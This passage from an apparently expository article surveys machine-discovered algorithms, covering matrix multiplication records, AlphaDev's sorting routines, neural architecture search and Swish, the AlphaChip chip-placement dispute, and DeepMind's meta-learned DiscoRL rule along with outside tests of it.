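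*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) cut the modulo-2 record for 7×7 matrices from 248 multiplications to 245, using one graphics chip to run more than a billion search steps a second. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) improved the records for 207 of the 680 formats with dimensions from 2 to 16, using a laptop and a desktop computer. Only about a tenth of those improvements came directly from random flips. Most came from a better way of building large schemes out of small ones, which one mathematician devised in 2002 and another later generalised.

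Perminov's work also shows that a scheme may work in one kind of arithmetic but not another. One scheme multiplies a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 73 multiplications modulo 2, but it cannot be converted to work with ordinary numbers. Perminov's program therefore tests whether each new modulo-2 scheme can be converted and discards those that fail.

The choice of coefficients limited AlphaTensor too, because in ordinary arithmetic it could use only whole numbers from −2 to 2. It could not have found the 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve later discovered, because that scheme uses complex numbers. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of coefficients may exclude efficient algorithms, and suggest that a future system might search for the set as well.

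### The limit for very large matrices

Theorists are more interested in how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger. Strassen's method multiplies *N*×*N* matrices in about *N*^2.81 operations, and AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme gives an exponent of 2.778 for arithmetic modulo 2. By 2024, theorists had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, using methods impractical for matrices of any realistic size. Many expected the true limit to be 2.

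In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable for matrix multiplication. The proof did not give an explicit algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) each construct one. In November OpenAI published a 111-page proof that no method can do better than 9/4, and reported that it had formalised the result in the proof checker Lean for algorithms that use no division. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) notes that the result will not change practical computing, because it concerns only how the number of operations grows with matrix size.

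These proofs do not determine the best schemes for small matrices. For 4×4 matrices, OpenAI's general lower bound is only 12 multiplications. The proofs also rely on a theory of how tensors behave, which can't be expressed in AlphaTensor's game. A player of that game can produce one scheme at a time but can't prove that a better one is impossible.

### AlphaDev and the three-element sort

Sorting programs usually divide a long list into smaller and smaller pieces, and many sort the smallest pieces with special routines for three, four or five elements. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaDev, which also builds on AlphaZero, to write these short routines.

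AlphaDev writes in assembly language, in which each instruction makes the processor do one small thing, such as comparing two numbers or copying a number from one register (a storage slot in the processor) to another. Each move in its game adds one instruction to the program. The unfinished program then runs on test lists, and AlphaDev receives the contents of the registers and memory. Its reward depends on how many numbers are in the right place and how fast the program is. For some of the shortest routines, the reward used the number of instructions as a proxy for speed.

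The shortest routines are easy to check for correctness. The steps taken by a program that only compares and copies numbers depend only on the numbers' order, and three numbers can come in just 13 orders, counting ties.

For three numbers, the best human routine had 18 instructions and AlphaDev's had 17. Both first put the second and third numbers, B and C, in order, so that B is no larger than C. They then compare the first number, A, with C and put the larger last. The smaller of the two still has to be compared with B to decide which goes first.

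The human routine copies S into the register for first place, then replaces it with B if B is smaller. AlphaDev's routine omits the copy, so the register still contains A. There are two cases:

- If A is no larger than C, then S is A, which is already in the register.
- If A is larger than C, then S is C. B is no larger than C, so B belongs in first place and replaces A anyway.

If A = 4, B = 1 and C = 3, the 4 goes last and S, the smaller of A and C, is 3. The register for first place still contains 4, but 1 replaces it and 3 goes in the middle, so there was no need to copy S into that register first.

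Mankowitz and colleagues also gave AlphaDev routines that accept lists of varying length, and it saved more instructions there.

| Routine | Human instructions | AlphaDev's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 elements | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 elements | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 elements | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 4 elements | 66 | 37 |

The human routine for up to four elements checks the list's length and jumps to a separate routine for that length. For a list of three or four, AlphaDev's version starts by sorting the first three elements, then inserts the fourth, if there is one, with a shorter piece of code. Programmers have long known how to insert an element into a sorted list, so this looks like a new combination of familiar steps. Leaving out a copy in the three-element sort is a smaller change, but specialists had apparently overlooked it.

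### How much AlphaDev's discovery was worth

Engineers translated AlphaDev's routines into C++, and the maintainers of LLVM's libc++, a widely used C++ standard library, accepted them. Google DeepMind (2023) reports that the new routines were up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 elements. The gain is small for long lists because most of the time goes into dividing them up, a step AlphaDev did not change. DeepMind argues that even a small saving adds up because programs run sorting routines trillions of times a day.

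The missing copy explains only part of the 70% speed-up. AlphaDev's routines also avoid branches, where the processor has to predict the next instruction and loses time when the prediction is wrong. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both changes for the speed-up, but programmers already knew about branch-free sorting.

Shortly after the paper appeared, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos showed that the language model GPT-4 could find the same unnecessary copy when he gave it the original code and asked for improvements. This is reasonable evidence against any suggestion that finding the shortcut required more than ordinary ingenuity. But Papailiopoulos already knew that these few instructions could be shortened and directed GPT-4 to them, while AlphaDev built the routine from scratch.

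Mankowitz and colleagues tested two simpler searches. The first, a brute-force search, confirmed that no three-element routine in their game is shorter than 17 instructions, but it took more than three days even with shortcuts, and they judged it infeasible for four elements or more. The second makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the good ones. It examined as many as 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev examined at most 12 million. This is good evidence that learning guided AlphaDev's search, although each program took AlphaDev much more computation because it used a large neural network to choose them.

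The programmer Cassio Neri then wrote a three-element routine by hand that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's, and described it in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023). This does not contradict the brute-force result, which covers only programs allowed by the rules people wrote for AlphaDev's game. AlphaDev had found the shortest program under those rules, which Neri did not have to follow.

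## Network designs and chip layouts

Google researchers have used RL to design neural networks and to lay out the chips that run them. This is closer to self-improvement than the work on sorting, because it works directly on AI systems and their hardware. People went on to use the resulting networks and chip layouts. But simpler methods sometimes did about as well, so it is hard to say how much RL contributed.

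### A network that writes network designs

A neural network's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. People usually choose it before training begins. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a second, smaller network called the controller to choose the architecture.

The controller outputs a design as a list of choices, such as the height, width and number of a layer's filters (small grids of weights that detect patterns in an image). A program builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset, and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward is this accuracy cubed, which widens the gap between good designs, so accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86. A policy gradient update then adjusts the controller.

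Testing each network design requires a whole training run. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics chips at once, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games.

The best design misclassified 4.47% of the test images, and the figure fell to 3.65% after Zoph and Le added 40 filters to every layer. The best network designed by people had an error rate of 3.46%, so the search came close to expert work but did not beat it. People had also chosen the type of layer, the available filter sizes, the rate at which designs grew deeper and the position of two layers that shrink the image. Skip connections carry a layer's output past the layers that follow, and removing them from one of the designs raised its error rate from 5.50% to 7.97%. Engineers already used skip connections, so the design looks like a good combination of known parts.

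The search did better with text. Zoph and Le used it to design a "cell", the unit that a recurrent network applies to each word in turn. The new cell beat the previous record on a standard test of text prediction, with a perplexity of 62.4 against 66.0 (lower is better). Zoph and Le also tried the cell in other language tasks, including translation, where it helped slightly. The controller itself was built from an older type of cell, the LSTM. They did not run the recursive experiment of building a new controller from the new cell and checking whether it found better designs. The controller's learning rule also stayed fixed, although a later system, DiscoRL, searched for learning rules.

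### Random search as a rival

Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search, which tries designs at random and keeps the best. When both had tried the same number of networks, the controller's best design was better than random search's, and its top designs were also better on average.

Later comparisons were less favourable to RL. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li, 2019) compared random search with ENAS, a leading method that also trains a controller by RL. Random search with early stopping, which abandons weak designs partway through training, did at least as well as ENAS on both an image benchmark and a text benchmark. A version of random search in which designs share trained weights did better still, and set a record for architecture search on the text benchmark. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, describes local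 search as another strong competitor. Local search is closely related to evolutionary methods, and works by making small changes to a design and keeping the ones that help.

The choice of search space can explain these results. If a share *q* of all possible designs is good enough, the chance that *k* random attempts include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

Trying 100 random designs gives a 99.4% chance of finding a good enough one if 5% of designs qualify, but only a 0.01% chance if one in a million does. People who already know what good networks look like can rule out most of the bad ones before the search begins, and then almost any search will work. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) points out that random search had done well in spaces of this kind. Random search also often matches more structured methods on a fixed budget because performance usually depends on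 only a few settings, as *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) explains.

On NASBench-101, a benchmark for architecture search, *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that the best of 2,000 random designs averaged 93.66% accuracy, while the best design in the space reached 94.18%. A cleverer search could therefore improve on random search by at most about half a percentage point on this benchmark, which is a real but small gain.

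*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two baselines that help show how much of a result is due to RL. The first is the average performance of a single random design, which measures the quality of the search space that people built. The second is the performance of the best of many random designs, which adds the benefit of trying many. Only the improvement over the second baseline, on the same budget, can be credited to RL.

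### Swish

Between its layers, a network applies an activation function to each number. The usual choice in 2017 was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, looked for a better one by training a small image network with each candidate and using its accuracy as the score. Their best find, which they named Swish, is

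f(*x*) = *x* · sigmoid(β*x*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With β = 1, Swish turns 2 into 1.76 and −1 into −0.27, so it resembles a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. Swish also beat ReLU in all nine types of model in the main comparison.

RL may have had little to do with the discovery of Swish. Ramachandran and colleagues built candidate activation functions from "core units", each of which applies two one-input functions and combines the results with a two-input function. They used RL for spaces with around a trillion candidates and tried every candidate in the small spaces. Swish needs only one core unit. With the 25 one-input and 10 two-input functions they list, there are 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 such units, few enough to test them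 all. One of the listed two-input functions was sigmoid(*x*₁) · *x*₂, which is Swish when *x*₁ = β*x* and *x*₂ = *x*.

The function was not entirely new either. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Swish with β = 1 is the same as the Sigmoid-weighted Linear Unit, which Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed for RL. The search found it independently and showed that it worked well in large image networks. That result is useful, but it is weak evidence that the search produced a new idea.

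Swish survives in today's language models through a layer called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The layer multiplies its input *x* by two different weight matrices, W and V, and computes

(Swish(*x*W) ⊗ *x*V) W₂

where ⊗ multiplies matching entries and W₂ is a third matrix. The first product thus controls how much of the second gets through. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) describes SwiGLU as the most widely used layer of its kind in recent language models, and the dense versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 use it, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

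SwiGLU fixes β at 1, so these models use exactly the function that Elfwing and colleagues proposed, in a layer that a person designed. Nobody fully understands why SwiGLU works so well. Shazeer credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theory poorly understood.

### How AlphaChip places components

A block of a computer chip contains large components called macros, such as memory arrays, and a huge number of small ones called standard cells. In macro placement, the designer positions the macros so that they do not overlap and the standard cells and wires fit well around them. The Ariane processor, which both sides of the dispute below use as a test, has 133 macros and about 100,000 standard cells.

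A common estimate of the wire needed to connect a group of points is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains them. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) need a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy trained to place macros on a grid, one at a time. After the last macro, a simple program positions clusters of standard cells, treating the wires between them like springs. The system then calculates a "proxy cost", a weighted sum of estimated wire length, crowding of components and crowding of wires. The reward is the negative of this cost. The cost is a proxy because the true results, such as the chip's speed and power use, are known only after commercial software has placed every cell and routed every wire.

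The policy gets no reward until every macro is in place, so training it from scratch is slow. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore pre-trained it on 20 other blocks before adapting it to a new one. They reported that in under six hours it could produce layouts that matched or beat human designs in power, performance and area. According to their earlier preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the human designers had refined their layouts over several weeks with feedback from commercial software.

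Google used the method, later named AlphaChip, for its TPUs, the chips it trains its AI models on. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits AlphaChip with better layouts in each generation. These are the company's own figures, but they are good evidence that its engineers found the layouts useful, since a bad layout in a TPU would be very expensive.

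### The dispute

Critics doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing methods such as simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s. Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement, and keeps a change that worsens the layout's score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T starts high, so the search can escape a mediocre layout, and falls until the search accepts almost only improvements.

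Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), of the University of California, San Diego, reported that annealing and commercial software outperformed Google's published code. In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to Google's paper stating that critics had questioned its claims and that the journal's editors were investigating. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that the expert who had written an accompanying commentary retracted it.

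*Nature* finished its review in April 2024. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told Mirhoseini's team that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September the journal removed its note and published an addendum by the team. By then, Google had released the weights of a pre-trained AlphaChip.

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), the chip-design researcher Igor Markov argues that the addendum left every major concern unanswered. He objects that the *Nature* paper gave final chip measurements for only five blocks, all secret, and that its six-hour figure left out pre-training. The paper also did not compare RL with annealing on equal running time, and it claimed gains in signal timing, which the reward did not measure. Markov also repeats allegations of research misconduct from a former employee's lawsuit against Google. Goldie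 and colleagues deny the allegations and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the employee admitted having no evidence of fraud.

Goldie and colleagues' main technical reply is that Cheng's team did not test AlphaChip properly. The 2023 study used no pre-training, which Goldie's team compares to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. The study also collected experience with 26 processes instead of the original 512, stopped training too early and tested old manufacturing technologies. Goldie's team describes a blind trial from 2020 in which Google's engineers compared layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. The tools' licences prevented Google from publishing the full comparison.

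Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the programs that AlphaChip had beaten, according to the *Nature* paper. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and had co-written one of the two critical studies reviewed in the article. Mirhoseini, Goldie and Dean were defending their own work.

Cheng's team then repeated the tests to address most of these objections. Their paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, was accepted by a journal in December 2025. They started from Google's pre-trained weights, used 256 processes to collect training data, trained for twice the suggested length and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. They also strengthened the annealing by running 80 copies in parallel and periodically replacing all but the eight best with copies of those eight.

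Across three designs, each in three technologies, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases. It also beat AlphaChip on Google's public version of Ariane, at its original size and when doubled and quadrupled. The commercial tool needed the least wire in eight of the nine cases. AlphaChip did better than annealing on total timing error in six, but that measure is very noisy. Nine runs of AlphaChip on one design gave errors from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

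The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor and one of the larger designs, show how much the choice of measure matters. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Total timing error (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.31 |
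| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | – |

The human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. Among 30 layouts of another design, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.09 between proxy cost and total timing error, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In reply to a similar finding, Goldie and colleagues had said that weak proxies are normal in machine learning and that the weights in the cost need adjusting for each technology. Cheng's sample also contained only layouts with a low proxy cost, which tends to make a correlation look weaker. Even so, a better optimiser is of limited use if lowering the proxy cost does not improve the chip. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from expert layouts instead. This may well produce better chips, but a reward based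 on what experts already do is less likely to lead a system to methods they do not know.

The new study does not settle how AlphaChip performs on TPU blocks, because Google has not released them. Communications of the ACM, which published Markov's article, asked Google for benchmark results and did not receive them. AlphaChip could perform better on TPU blocks than on public designs, since it was pre-trained on similar blocks. Cheng's team also left out a newer program that Google now recommends for placing standard cells, because they wanted to test the method in the original paper.

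The public evidence favours the critics on RL itself. AlphaChip produces usable layouts, but simulated annealing usually does better on the objective AlphaChip was trained to minimise.

### Why the budget matters

In Cheng's comparison on BlackParrot, annealing achieved a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip, even though AlphaChip used 24 times as much computation. This makes annealing's result more impressive than it would have been with equal computation.

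Pre-training complicates the accounting, because its cost can be spread over many blocks. Suppose it costs P once, adapting the policy costs *f* per block and annealing costs *s* per block, for layouts of equal quality. For *n* blocks, RL costs P + *nf* and annealing costs *ns*, so RL becomes cheaper when

*n* > P / (*s* − *f*), provided that *f* is less than *s*

Markov is right that leaving out P makes RL look better than it is on a single block, though P does matter less with each additional block, as Google says. But if the adaptation alone takes 24 times as much compute as annealing, as it did on BlackParrot, RL will use more compute however many blocks it places. It would then have to produce better layouts to justify the extra compute. Google's blind trial suggests that RL produced better layouts than the commercial tools of 2020, but the published account of that trial does not include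 annealing.

### Chips designed by the AI that runs on them

Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to build self-improving systems by designing chips, software and AI models together. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a language model that it trained from scratch, a general-purpose variant of the model its chip-design platform uses. Ripple-65B Preview scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of agentic coding. The company calls this the best result for a US open-weight model. Coding skill is useful in chip design, but the score does not measure whether the model designs better chips.

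A better chip could help train a better model, which could then help design the next chip. This would be recursive self-improvement only if each model were also a better chip designer than the last. AlphaChip's pre-training is a small-scale test of this, because it is supposed to make the policy better at placing blocks it has never seen. Giving the untrained and pre-trained policies the same block and the same budget is a swap test, and Google's results differed from those of Cheng and colleagues. On Ariane, Google's untrained policy took 48 hours to get close to the result its pre-trained policy reached in six. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Ariane, the two policies took about equally long to reach a good layout. But on a quadrupled version of Ariane, with 532 macros, the untrained policy failed to learn, while the pre-trained one succeeded.

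## DiscoRL, a learning rule found by machine

People wrote the learning rules of AlphaZero, AlphaTensor and AlphaChip, and those rules stayed fixed while the systems learned. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL instead searched for a learning rule. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that DiscoRL found a rule that trains agents to higher scores on 57 Atari games than any published rule designed by people. RL had produced a better RL method, which raises the question of whether the new method could produce an even better one.

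### Two levels of learning

DiscoRL uses meta-learning, in which one system learns the rule by which another system learns. At the lower level, many agents play video games, each agent with its own neural network and its own game. They all learn by the same rule, which is a neural network called the meta-network. At the upper level, an optimiser adjusts the meta-network's weights to raise the agents' scores.

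The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it changes the agents in arbitrary ways. As it improves, the agents learn faster and reach higher scores. The researchers then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch, including on games they did not use in the discovery.

At each step of a game, an agent in state *s* produces five outputs, three of them separately for each possible action *a*.

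| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π(*s*) | The policy, a probability for each action |
| *y*(*s*) | A vector (a list of numbers) with no preset meaning |
| *z*(*s*, *a*) | Another vector with no preset meaning, for each action |
| *q*(*s*, *a*) | The action value, the future reward that the agent expects after the action |
| *p*(*s*, *a*) | A prediction of the agent's own policy after the action |

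The action value is a human idea. It is a kind of value function, which estimates future reward. TD-Gammon's estimate of the likely result was an early value function. But nobody specified what *y* and *z* should predict.

The meta-network reads a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended. It works through the steps in reverse, so later events can influence what the agent learns about an earlier action. For each step it sets targets π̂, *ŷ* and *ẑ*, and the agent changes its weights θ to reduce

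L(θ) = E[D(π̂, π) + D(*ŷ*, *y*) + D(*ẑ*, *z*) + L_aux]

E is the average over the agent's experience, D measures how far an output is from its target, and L_aux trains *q* and *p* towards targets that people defined. For example, if the agent gave a probability of 10% to a jump that then earned a large reward, a good meta-network would usually set a target above 10%.

The targets for *y* and *z* affect what the agent does only indirectly, because the meta-network takes these vectors as input when it sets targets for the policy. The meta-network therefore has to learn both what the agent should predict and how to use the predictions, and neither is useful without the other.

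### The meta-gradient

To improve the meta-network, the optimiser has to know how a small change in it would have affected the agents' scores. This quantity is the meta-gradient:

∇_η J(η) ≈ E[∇_η θ · ∇_θ J(θ)]

Here η stands for the meta-network's weights, J(θ) is the expected total reward of an agent with weights θ, and J(η) is the average of J(θ) over many games and agents that learn by the rule. The first factor describes how the rule affected the agent's weights, and the second how those weights affect the agent's reward.

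A toy rule with one adjustable number, its step size η, shows how the calculation works. Suppose the agent has a single weight θ, which starts at 0, and its reward is −(θ − 3)², which is highest when θ is 3. Each update adds η · 2(3 − θ) to θ. If η is 0.1, the first update moves θ to 0.6 and the second moves it to 1.08.

After one update, θ is 6η, so a small increase in η raises θ by six times as much. The slope of the reward at θ = 0.6 is 4.8. The meta-gradient is therefore 6 × 4.8 = 28.8, which is positive, so a slightly larger step size would have given a higher reward.

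After two updates, η has affected θ through both of them. Its effect through the first update shrinks from 6 to 4.8, because a larger θ makes the second update smaller. Its direct effect on the second update adds another 4.8, for a total of 9.6. Multiplying this by the slope of the reward, which is now 3.84, gives a meta-gradient of about 36.9.

To work out how much the first effect shrinks, we need to find how the push changes as θ changes. The push is already a gradient, so this requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. DiscoRL takes the meta-gradient through 20 agent updates. Going back through an agent's whole training would need too much memory. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) describes the same limit for an earlier learned rule.

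DiscoRL's engineers reduced the computing resources needed by reorganising the calculation. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the technique on language models. It cut the memory used for temporary results by about three-quarters in 80% of configurations, and reduced the time per step by up to 25%.

### The 2020 predecessor

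*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already used meta-gradients to find a complete learning rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). LPG's agents output only a policy and a vector *y* of 30 numbers, with no value function. The rule came from 15 toy environments. Some were small grids where an agent collects objects, and others were chains of choices where the first choice determines a reward that arrives only at the end.

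LPG beat A2C, a standard human-designed method, in most of these environments. The upper level of the search also used a hand-designed policy gradient method, so the search found a rule that worked better on these tasks than the kind of method it relied on.

The researchers examined *y* and found that it had come to resemble a value function. A small network could recover the agent's expected future reward from *y* almost as accurately as from a conventional value estimate. *y* also contained information about rewards over shorter periods, which a single value estimate largely loses. When the researchers gave the agents a conventional value function instead and let the search find only the policy update, the rule it found was much worse.

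LPG also worked on Atari games, which are far more complex than the toy environments it was trained on. It reached superhuman scores on 14 of them, but scored lower than A2C overall. Its Atari results improved as the researchers added more toy environments, which suggested that more and harder environments might produce a general rule. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) tried choosing the environments automatically, and DiscoRL used complex games from the start.

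### A learned rule that people turned into a formula

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) changed only one part of PPO, a known policy gradient method that limits how far one round of updates can change the policy. PPO uses the ratio ρ, which is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and the advantage A, which is how much better the action did than the agent expected. If A is positive, PPO stops encouraging the action once ρ passes a fixed limit.

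Lu and colleagues replaced this limit with a penalty computed by a small neural network, which began close to PPO. They trained the network with evolution strategies, which make random changes to it, train agents with each version and move towards the changes that produced better agents. This avoids the bias from cutting a meta-gradient short. The search used one simulated robot task, called Ant, and took two days on a machine with four graphics chips. The learned rule also beat PPO on most of the other robot tasks.

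The researchers plotted how the penalty varied with ρ and A, picked out two features that appeared consistently, and wrote a formula to reproduce them. An agent using the formula maximises the average of ρA − *f*, where

*f* = ReLU(*u* − 2 tanh(*u*/2)), with *u* = (ρ − 1)A, if A is zero or positive

*f* = ReLU(*v* − 0.6 tanh(*v*/0.6)), with *v* = A ln ρ, if A is negative

For an action that did well, the push to raise its probability fades gradually, and it fades sooner if the advantage A is very large. Once the probability has risen by half, the push is 94% of its unpenalised strength when A is 1, but only 60% when A is 3. Fading sooner makes sense because an extreme advantage may come from a mistaken value estimate.

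The formula limits how far the probability of an action that did badly can fall. If A is −1, the formula lowers the probability to about 56% of its old value, and pushes it back up if it falls further. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that currently look poor, some of which may turn out to be good.

The formula, named Discovered Policy Optimisation, performed about as well as the neural network and can be written in a few lines of code. Neither feature was entirely new. Lu and colleagues compare the push back up to "rollback", which other researchers had already proposed for PPO, and many human-designed methods reward the policy for staying varied. But the search found both without being told about them, in a form that people could understand and reuse.

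The human starting point also mattered. When Lu and colleagues trained the penalty from scratch, it developed a limit like PPO's only for negative advantages, and the resulting agents were much weaker. The search was still improving when it stopped, so more computation might have narrowed the gap.

### DiscoRL's results

The DeepMind team ran the main discovery process twice, producing two learning rules. Disco57 came from the 57 Atari games. Disco103 came from those games plus the 16 games of ProcGen, which generates its levels at random, and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30.

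| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Beat all published rules | Similar to Disco57 |
| ProcGen | Beat published methods, unseen | Better than Disco57, but had seen the games |
| Crafter, a survival game | Competitive, unseen | Human level, unseen |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Third on the 2021 challenge leaderboard, unseen | Better than Disco57, unseen |

Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. The score is an interquartile mean, which is the average of the results without the top and bottom quarters. In that middle half, the agents' average margin over random play was almost 14 times the human margin. Disco57 also took less time than MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of each game.

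Disco57 came from the same Atari games it was tested on, so the Atari result alone would not show that the rule is general. The human-designed rules had a similar advantage, though, since researchers had spent a decade refining them on Atari. ProcGen and NetHack are better tests of generality. On NetHack, the team gave the agent no hand-designed subtasks or extra rewards for progress, so third place is impressive.

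The choice of training environments made a large difference. A rule discovered on simple grid-worlds was much weaker on Atari. Disco103 came from a broader range of games than Disco57 and did better on nearly everything else. It also came close to MuZero on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which neither discovery run had included. A rule probably has to be discovered on hard learning problems to handle them later.

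Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary Atari training runs. Oh and colleagues call this efficient because people usually need many more experiments to develop a rule by hand. But the figure excludes the work of designing the discovery method, and across all 57 games the total is about 34 billion steps. Discovering Disco57 used 1,024 Google TPU cores for 64 hours, and Disco103 used 2,048 cores for 60 hours.

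The published comparisons are mainly with human-designed rules, so they do not show whether another search method would have found an equally good rule with the same computation. Random search worked well for network designs, but it would have little chance of finding a good rule here because the meta-network has so many adjustable numbers. There are 754,778, according to the programmer Asystemoffields, who converted the released rule to another software library as *disco-103*. Evolution strategies are a more plausible alternative, because Lu and colleagues used them successfully on a smaller problem.

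### What the discovered predictions respond to

Like LPG's vector, DiscoRL's *y* and *z* could have become ordinary value functions, but the researchers' analysis suggests that they became something different. The predictions often rise sharply just before an important event, such as a large reward. They also contain information about how varied the agent's future choices will be, which would let the learning rule distinguish an upcoming open decision from one where the agent strongly favours a single action.

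The researchers also checked which parts of the screen affected each output. The discovered predictions depended on different parts than the policy and the value function did, which is further evidence that the predictions carry separate information.

Finally, when the team changed the agent's predictions about later states, the targets for earlier ones changed considerably. The meta-network had therefore learned a form of bootstrapping, which means using a later prediction to correct an earlier one. Tesauro built this method into TD-Gammon by hand, whereas DiscoRL learned both the method and the meaning of the predictions it was applied to.

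These results make DiscoRL a better candidate for a new idea than the formula from Lu and colleagues, since nobody had specified predictions of this kind. But nobody has turned the predictions into a short formula. Researchers can describe some of the events the predictions respond to, but they can't yet explain exactly how the rule uses the predictions. That makes it hard to tell how much of the rule is new, and hard for people to build on it.

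### Tests outside DeepMind

DeepMind released the code and Disco103's weights, so others could test them. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed method that DeepMind published in 2015, on six tasks. The table gives the average final score of five agents, and higher is better.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | 94 | 188 |
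| Breakout | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four of the six, but the conditions were very different from those in the *Nature* article. The agents had small networks and trained for 4 million steps, compared with DeepMind's 200 million. In the Atari games, they read the console's memory instead of the screen. The results do not contradict DeepMind's, but they are good evidence that Disco103 is not better than older methods in every setting.

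Gaspard also ran the discovery procedure on a small scale, using 16 games whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks. The run took about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule trained better agents than its random starting version on all 26 test games, including the six above, but it did worse than DQN on most of them. This was only one run, but it shows that the procedure can work outside DeepMind and without human-designed games.

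Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on tasks in which agents learn alongside partners, which is harder because each partner's behaviour changes during training. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The agent had not become better on its own, and the team's gain depended on changes in the partner.

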